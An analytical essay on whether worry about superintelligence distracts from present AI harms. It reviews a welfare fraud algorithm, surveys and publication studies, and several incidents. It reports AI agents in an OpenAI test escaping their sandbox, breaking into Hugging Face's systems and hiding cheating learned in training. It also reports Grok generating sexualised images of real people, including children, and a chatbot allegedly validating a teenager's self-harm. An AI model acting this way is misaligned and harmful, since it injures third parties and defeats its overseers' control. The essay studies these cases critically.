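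Amsterdam wanted its welfare fraud algorithm to help it investigate fewer people, find more of the faulty applications, and avoid bias. The city gave journalists its code and documents when they asked, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what they found. The program used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which stated gender or ethnic background. It was trained on past investigations, so it actually learned to predict which applications caseworkers would think worth investigating. The city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective.

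"Fair" can mean several things for such a program. The table converts Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the first version into numbers per 1,000 applicants:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

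The program treated Dutch citizens worse by the third measure and everyone else worse by the others. The city chose to equalise the second measure across groups, reasoning that needless investigations are harmful and each group should bear its share of them.

No choice would have satisfied everyone. The figures imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with about 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If the program wrongly flagged 100 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would have a 19% chance of being flagged, and non-Dutch ones a 25% chance. Equalising those chances would make the number of wrong flags unequal again. The conflict disappears only if the program never flags anyone wrongly. Lighthouse Reports says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another, but that is too strong,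 because a more accurate program could reduce several at once.

The city retrained the program, giving more weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities whom investigators had cleared and less to those they had found worth investigating. It did the reverse for applicants with Western nationalities. On the test data, this nearly eliminated the gap between the two groups, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

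Between June and August 2023 the city used the new version on all incoming applications, with real consequences for applicants. The bias reversed, and the program was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find something barely changed. In November the city announced it would shelve the project, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists it as out of use.

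The program set off too many alarms, probably because more than half the cases in its training data were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Its analysis is also weaker because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself, and it couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

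In this case alignment failed but control worked. The city had decided in advance what would count as unfair, measured it, and stopped the program within months, although by then it had needlessly investigated some people that summer. One fear about superintelligent machines is that a fault might seem fixed in testing and return in use. Something similar happened here on a small scale, and it can be explained without supposing that the program concealed anything, because the correction did not carry over to new applicants under new conditions.

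People disagreed about whether a better correction would have made Smart Check acceptable. In a feature republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, de Koning saw the system as progress towards fairer welfare, while de Zwart thought it endangered recipients' rights in a way no technical change could fix. If de Zwart is right, the mistake was to let software decide whom to suspect, and a perfectly aligned version would have been objectionable too. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a call for vulnerable groups to take part in designing such systems. That could help with both complaints if the participants are allowed to reject the system.

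### Sexualised pictures on request

The most widely reported harm from generated images began in the last days of 2025. Users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed, and post the results.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that showed children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The nonprofit extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative count of 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

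The figure for children is based on about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction. Guessing ages from pictures adds more uncertainty. These uncertainties affect the exact number, but not the conclusion that Grok produced such images on a very large scale.

Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that Ofcom, the British regulator, wrote to X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Ofcom then opened a formal investigation, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, into whether X broke its duties to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Musk accused Britain of looking for an excuse for censorship. X restricted the feature on 14 January, though Engadget reports that the separate Grok app apparently still undressed people.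 The European Commission also began an investigation. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules, such as the ban on "nudification" tools that took effect that week, or should enforce the ones it has.

In Gabriel's terms, Grok was aligned with its users' instructions but badly misaligned with moral values, because it gave no weight to the interests of the people in the photographs. LaCroix would place the fault on his principals axis. Both descriptions are accurate but add little, since it doesn't take a theory of human values to know that a chatbot shouldn't undress strangers. X also had control over Grok, as it showed when it restricted the feature. The main failure was that the company didn't act until governments and the public objected, and Ofcom is right to focus its questions on the company's conduct.

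The Hindustan Times article *From murders to suicides* lists several lawsuits over ChatGPT, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm to misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

The parents' claims are allegations. If they are right, this was a clearer case of misalignment than Grok, because OpenAI did not want its product to behave that way. A chatbot that has learned to agree with people may please most of them, but agreement is a dangerous proxy for help. OpenAI says the harm came from how their son used the product, not from a fault in it. That defence is weaker if the company could have predicted that some unhappy teenagers would confide in a chatbot.

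### Agents that attacked a real company

Unlike these systems, the AI agents in the 2026 incidents tried to get around the people in charge of them. Those incidents are the best evidence so far that the control problem can arise before superintelligence.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July that was supposed to keep them isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

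An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by two people from environmental policy who claim no expertise in AI, argues that the incident reflects ordinary failures of training and security. It sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In its account, OpenAI's training rewarded undetected cheating, which taught the agents to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured sandbox, and switched off safeguards that protect its commercial products. The essay compares such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to extremes to find out how it fails.

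Most of this explanation is convincing, and OpenAI can use it to work out what to fix. But somebody who believes in the control problem can accept nearly all of it, because the problem doesn't require a machine to have volition. A system that learns to cheat because cheating raises its reward is misaligned in the same way as the boat-racing program in CoastRunners. Unlike that program, these agents carried the habit into an unfamiliar setting and concealed it.

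The comparison with test flights is also incomplete, because a test pilot accepts the risk and engineers clear the area below, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. For a week, the company had the means to shut the agents down but did not know that it should.

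The essay's other main objection is that "misalignment" is incoherent, because people apply it both when a model follows instructions (to help make a biological weapon, say) and when it ignores them (by hacking a website to find an answer). This is a fair complaint about careless usage, but one concept can cover both cases. An accountant who falsifies the books because her boss asked her to is a bad accountant, and so is one who disobeys her boss and falsifies them to meet a target. People who use the term need to say whose wishes or which standards the system has violated.

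The essay is more convincing when it says that these incidents don't show a superintelligent agent with plans of its own. According to METR, the agents were trying to get information about a score, a narrow aim that came from their situation. They also didn't stop OpenAI from containing them once it found out.

The incident was a temporary failure of both alignment and control, and it had ordinary causes. The dispute is over whether such failures will recur. If the essay is right, agents should stop behaving this way once developers catch cheating in training and set tasks that can be solved, even if the sandbox is imperfect. If the control problem is the better diagnosis, each repair should work only until more capable agents find a way around it. Developers could test the first prediction now by training two models that are identical except that one is trained with better detection of cheating,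 then giving both the same tasks in a sealed copy of the internet.

### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect cases like these. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which one could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database stores reports of individual cases, including an article about New York's letter to Optum's parent company.

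Each entry records an event that somebody noticed and reported, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single entry about some 3 million pictures. The Optum case concerns one product, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the whole industry predicted cost in the same way. They could examine this product only because they had unusual access to its data, so the same fault in another company's program might never be reported in the news.

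The entries can also be less precise than their sources. The OECD's summary of the Grok case, which is labelled as AI-generated, describes all 3 million images as "non-consensual". The original estimate, as The New York Times describes it, was of sexualised images, and it didn't establish consent in each case.

The databases also do not record how much people use AI. If the number of entries doubled while people used AI three times as much, recorded incidents per use would fall by a third. A rising total may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people use it more, or that journalists pay it more attention.

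A better database could reduce these problems in measuring present harms, but no database could show how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is. Human extinction could never be recorded, because nobody would be left to report it. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 26% every year, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through ten years without one. A clean record of that length therefore could not confidently rule out a risk far higher than almost anyone fears. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but the systems of 2026 differ greatly from those of 2016.

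Databases can record events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as agents escaping from a test. Engineers learn from near misses in this way, but they also need to know how often a near miss turns into a disaster, which a count of escapes doesn't show. Ten recorded escapes a year would mean a yearly risk of nearly 10% if each had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, but one in 100,000 if each had a one-in-a-million chance.

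## Surveys and experiments on what people worry about

Part of the distraction argument is about what people think, which records of AI incidents don't measure. If talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms, people who hear a lot of it should worry less about discrimination, lost jobs or forged videos than they otherwise would.

Much of the early support for the idea that superintelligence distracts from other AI issues was expert opinion. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the topic drew attention away from AI's opportunities and from critical voices. The study didn't test whether they were right about how stories affect the public.

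### Three experiments with headlines

Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), have since tested part of the claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to suit the results.

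In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in how they were written.

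Participants then rated various harms. Study 1 used a single question about how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each one. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how serious it would be. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in Study 3 they used all the questions. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the average ratings:

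| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correcting for the number of tests, only three of these effects are statistically significant: both figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second. The headlines about catastrophe therefore made people a little more worried about catastrophe, with no consistent sign that they reduced other worries. In Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but about equally serious if they happened.

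One result favours the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Study 3 didn't reproduce this result, and its estimate makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points. Headlines might therefore distract people slightly from immediate harms, but these experiments suggest that a large effect is unlikely.

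The paper's title overstates this evidence by saying that such stories "do not distract". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Comparing the headlines with a control group that read nothing also understates how much they could distract from present harms, since an editor with one page to fill may print a story about extinction in place of one about a welfare algorithm. Participants could rate every harm nine out of ten, while a foundation has to divide its money among causes. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, which force people to choose, but they dropped them from the third and didn't use them in their main test. An experiment in which people divided a fixed sum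 between present harms and catastrophe would test the critics' claim more directly.

### People who make decisions

An online survey with five headlines also can't measure the effects of years of such stories, or their effects on editors, funders, legislators and researchers. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied one of the groups that the Zurich experiments missed. They surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in the spring of 2022, and 504 in May and June of 2023, when the first public warnings about extinction were at their height.

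Most of the officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Most also favoured policies on specific problems such as data privacy, unemployment caused by AI, and the safety and fairness of AI systems. Support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, especially among Republicans. These results are not what one would expect if talk of extinction had driven present harms off the agenda. But ChatGPT was also released between the surveys, so we can't tell from the figures what the officials would have thought without the warnings. Many officials also said they knew too little to make decisions about AI.

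Fear of catastrophe could more easily shape policy in national security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. The result suggests that people with influence over policy share the worry, but not that it has led them to neglect anything else.

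### The public before and after September 2026

The warnings from Coxon and Hubinger in September 2026 exposed the public to far more talk of extinction than five headlines could. Many Americans were already worried. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would escape human control.

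Ordinary economic worries were also common. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A month later, Balara (2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. Semafor covered a poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next decade.

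On 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In an October AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. One interviewee, a truck driver from Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job, because he could imagine driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night.

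A month after the alarm, concern about jobs was still about as common as concern about control. This is some evidence against the distraction argument, because a large drop in concern about jobs should have been visible. A small drop might not be, since the polls before and after September came from different organisations and used different questions. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) puts the share who say this at 71% in May, according to The Economist and YouGov, while AP-NORC found 64% in October. Given the differences between the polls, the lower figure does not establish that the alarm made people more relaxed.

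Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Repeated polling can show a trend but not its cause. However, this rise came before Coxon's resignation, so his warning can't explain it.

Concern about control extends beyond English-speaking countries. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 59% of 1,800 Russians surveyed in November 2026 thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified, and 31% thought they were exaggerated. People over 60 were the most likely to call the fears justified (68%), and people under 30 were the least likely (49%).

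### The probabilities that researchers give

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, an organisation that focuses on existential risk. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes the method and results. AI Impacts e-mailed 19,874 researchers who had published in one of six leading conferences or journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

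The survey's most quoted question concerns the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

People often repeat this result as if it were only about extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But a researcher who saw a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance that people would survive under the permanent control of machines would also have answered 10%.

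The median had been 5% a year earlier. The doubling may reflect only a small shift in researchers' opinions, because people tend to give round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, and if that share had been two points lower, the median would have been below 10%.

The low response rate could matter more. If researchers who gave at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 34%, not 51%, and if they were half as likely, about 68%. Staff at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names.

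Interviews with such staff don't fill this gap very well. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with 12 current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of extinction at about one in two, and another, Neel Nanda, at 10% or more. But Palisade admits it recruited through its own contacts and that people with something to say were the most likely to accept.

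### The worries that researchers name

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, arguing that it treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a related complaint about an earlier AI Impacts survey and linked it to the distraction argument.

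In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues sent a survey to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the survey, but only about 5.3% completed it. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, sometimes placing one answer in two or three.

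Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. They urge policymakers to deal with harms that are already clearly concerning instead of speculating about future ones.

The 3.4% who named existential risk is not far below the 4.5% who named bias, the 4.0% who named privacy and the 3.8% who named inequality. With 51 categories, most were bound to be small, so the low figure for bias doesn't mean that researchers think discrimination is unimportant. Alignment and control was a separate category, named by 4.0%. Together with existential risk, it accounts for at most 7.4%, about the same as jobs. The survey does show that researchers have many different worries and that superintelligence isn't the main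 one for most of them.

About half the respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and they were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). They were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%), though one might expect the opposite if fear of powerful AI distracted people from ordinary concerns. This evidence is weak because people who disagreed were much more likely to name hype (10% against 2%), which left fewer of them to name anything else.

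O'Donovan's team, like AI Impacts, has a point of view, since it includes Jack Stilgoe, one of the critics quoted in Prospect. Each team asked a question likely to bring out the worries it considers important, but their results are compatible. When AI Impacts asked how concerning various developments would be over the next 30 years, 83% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A researcher can give human extinction or disempowerment a probability of 10% and still worry more about forged videos, which already exist.

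A much smaller survey suggests that this order held after the alarm. Cybernews, a media outlet, questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% chose structural effects, such as economic disruption and the concentration of power. With so few respondents, the gap between the top two answers could easily be due to chance. Fewer chose misalignment, though more than four in ten put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more.

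Researchers also disagree about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% were most optimistic about faster progress over the next five years, 34% about slower progress and 29% about the current pace. However, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. In the later Cybernews survey, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt.

### What expert opinion can settle

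Researchers' predictions of when such machines will arrive are inconsistent. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the answer was 2042. It also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. At least one is probably wrong by decades, and the survey can't show which.

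The expected date has also moved closer across AI Impacts' surveys, whose respondents gave 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey, carried out more than a decade earlier, that already found even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Part of the difference between this survey and AI Impacts' must come from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

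*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that AI experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, because it has never happened. Nobody can check whether the people who say 10% are right about 10% of the time. Hinton, who defended the 10% estimate, seems to accept this, since he says "Nobody knows how to estimate it" in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

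The Forecasting Research Institute tries to build such a record by asking a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public to predict specific events, then checking their predictions. The experts often disagree widely. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, while the typical expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

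In late spring 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. This question is clearer than AI Impacts' because it covers only deaths, not "disempowerment". A Bloomberg article, published in a Greek version by Insider.gr, calls the institute's polls the best attempt Bloomberg knows of. The article concludes that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably won't, but that the odds are still worrying. A forecaster's record on mathematics or employment may be a poor guide here, because someone can correctly predict how capable machines will become without knowing whether they would turn against people.

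Surveys can therefore measure how much researchers disagree about superintelligence. About half of those who answered the AI Impacts survey gave a probability of at least 10% to extinction or something comparably bad. This makes it hard to dismiss the danger as the obsession of a few insiders, but also hard to claim that the field expects disaster. Even if researchers all agreed, they could all be wrong. They read the same papers, use the same models and follow the same news, so the 1,489 answers to the question about extinction are far from independent, and none of the respondents has observed a superintelligent machine.

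## Publications, funding and law

People can worry about extinction and discrimination at once, but money and legislative time are limited. Records of who writes papers together, who receives grants, and which laws pass can therefore help test the claims that talk of superintelligence diverts researchers and money from work on present harms and distorts the law.

### How far apart the researchers are

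Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then searched them for 114 keywords typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics. In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, this search found most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones. So they used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

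Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to assign each paper to a camp. Papers with only safety keywords counted as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed, regardless of the proportion. They classified each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
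| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

The safety keywords here cover much more than superintelligence. They include "loss of control" and "power-seeking", but also "AI robustness", "human feedback" and "validation". The term "machine ethics" is on the ethics list.

The study's main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship links join two people from the same camp. This is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, because the network contains only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them are mixed. If 83.1% of the links joined two people who worked purely on safety or purely on ethics, mixed authors would have only about a fifth as many links each as everyone else. That is implausible, since people who publish more have more chances to gain co-authors and to become mixed.

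Roytburg and Miller most likely either dropped the mixed authors from this calculation or assigned each of them to a side, but their paper doesn't explain which. They also report that 73.5% of the links involving a safety researcher are with other safety researchers, and that the figure for ethics is 68.2%. All three percentages fit if, out of every 100 links, about 47 are within safety, 36 are within ethics and 17 run between them, which leaves no room for a separate mixed group.

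Dropping the authors who publish on both safety and ethics makes the two camps look further apart, because it removes half the network, including the people most likely to connect the camps. Assigning each of these authors to one camp has the same effect, because it hides that they work in both. Someone with three papers on safety and two on ethics would be classed as a safety researcher, and her work with other safety researchers would count as evidence of separation.

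Even so, the camps are partly separate. 83% of co-authorship links join people from the same camp, compared with the roughly 51% expected for camps of these sizes if people chose co-authors without regard to camp.

The study has weaker evidence for its claim that contact between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how scientists collaborate in general.

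The measured distance between the two fields also depends on how many co-authorship steps are counted. Within three steps, 1.8% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 4.1% of safety pairs and 2.3% of ethics pairs. Within five steps, the figures are 16.9%, 23.6% and 15.0%, so at that range an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

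None of this shows that one camp takes anything from the other. A hospital's surgeons and accountants rarely write papers together either, and that isn't evidence that the surgeons are using the accountants' budget. Counting the authors in the same data who published only on ethics before 2023 and only on safety afterwards could be a better test of diversion. Some of the 2,328 mixed authors may have made that switch, while others may work on both.

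Ethics research doesn't seem to have shrunk. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) counts 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2024, up from 992 in 2023, and reports a rise every year since 2019. A large diversion of research away from ethics might have started to show in 2024, the year after the pause letter. But the responsible AI category includes safety as well as fairness and privacy, so growth in one could hide a fall in another.

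### What safety researchers study

The critics' argument assumes that AI safety research is largely about superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked this in *AI Safety for Everyone* by reviewing 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two large databases for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They ended their search on 1 November 2023.

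The reviewers sorted the papers into eight groups by the kind of risk each one addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training pictures that cause an image classifier to fail. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, and included papers on machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction, along with the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Kasirzadeh, one of the reviewers, adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy.

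Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is good evidence that "AI safety" means much more than fear of a superintelligent agent. It is weaker evidence against the critics, who were not objecting to work on problems such as mislabelled pictures. A search for "robust" will find much ordinary engineering, including work by people who have never thought about extinction. The review also omits, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the writing on superintelligence appears. A critic could accept every number in the review and still argue that the small group at the bottom gets too much funding and press coverage.

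Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) cover some of the missing work in a later, larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main ethics conferences. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they added papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers to the 383 from their first review. The near-equal totals result from how they collected the papers and don't show that the two fields are the same size.

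The differences are roughly what the critics would expect. Ethics papers deal mostly with discrimination and often involve the people a system affects, which safety papers almost never do. Safety papers deal more with badly specified systems and with understanding how models work internally, and contain little on reducing bias. Ethics researchers study AI's present effects on workers and the environment in much more detail, while safety researchers are more concerned with a world after artificial general intelligence.

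Both fields work on explaining models' decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak regulation and, increasingly, malicious use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find the most striking overlap in methods for learning human values and preferences. Both fields therefore work on the value alignment problem, though researchers from the two fields rarely write papers on it together.

The language of the two fields is also converging, mainly because safety papers are coming to resemble ethics papers. If superintelligence were drawing ethics researchers away from their subject, one might expect ethics papers to move toward safety papers instead. The measure is crude because it compares the general similarity of titles and abstracts, and according to the study, some of the convergence may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write. The study leaves the effect of funding open.

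### Research inside companies

The two subjects could compete directly for a company's research budget. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while their attention to bias declined.

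Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for risks that appear once people use a system, such as misinformation, medical errors and flattery. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these, compared with 6% of the universities'. They found six company papers on how AI influences people's behaviour, and none on addiction or on users who form relationships with chatbots.

This is the best evidence in the publication record for diversion, because it shows attention to one subject growing as attention to another shrinks within the same organisations. Strauss and colleagues blame the shift on both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, the belief that the model itself might become dangerous. They give historical reasons for the second cause, such as the influence of Bostrom's work on early alignment research, but they don't test how much each contributed.

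Their own figures point more towards commerce. The table adjusts for papers that several institutions wrote together:

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |

As a share of everything they published, companies wrote about twice as much as universities on accuracy and about a third as much on misinformation. Inaccuracy and misinformation are both present harms, so fear of superintelligence wouldn't explain why companies study one and neglect the other. Commercial incentives might, since customers leave a chatbot that invents facts, whereas the damage from misinformation falls mostly on other people. This is weak evidence because the numbers are small and depend on keywords. A better test would be whether companies whose leaders often talk about extinction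 reduced their work on bias more than companies whose leaders don't.

Published papers can also mislead about companies. Strauss and colleagues note that firms have started to keep more of their findings private. A company that expects lawsuits over bias also has a reason not to publish what it knows.

### Searches and grants in 2023

In early figures for 2023, the year of the pause letter, Google searches for "AI ethics" rose by about one standard deviation after that spring's warnings, and searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half as much. In a simple statistical model meant to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most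 of the other effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The model would be right only if nothing else drove both kinds of search. That is unlikely, since GPT-4 came out a week before the pause letter.

Grants to three groups that work on present harms give a more concrete picture. The table spreads each grant evenly over the years it covered:

| Recipient | Donor | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
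|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| AI for the People | MacArthur Foundation | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

These increases are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but two foundations and three small recipients are too few to show that the whole field prospered. Foundations also take months to decide, so some of these decisions may have begun before the warnings. In November of that year, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but they set no timetable.

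### Grants since then

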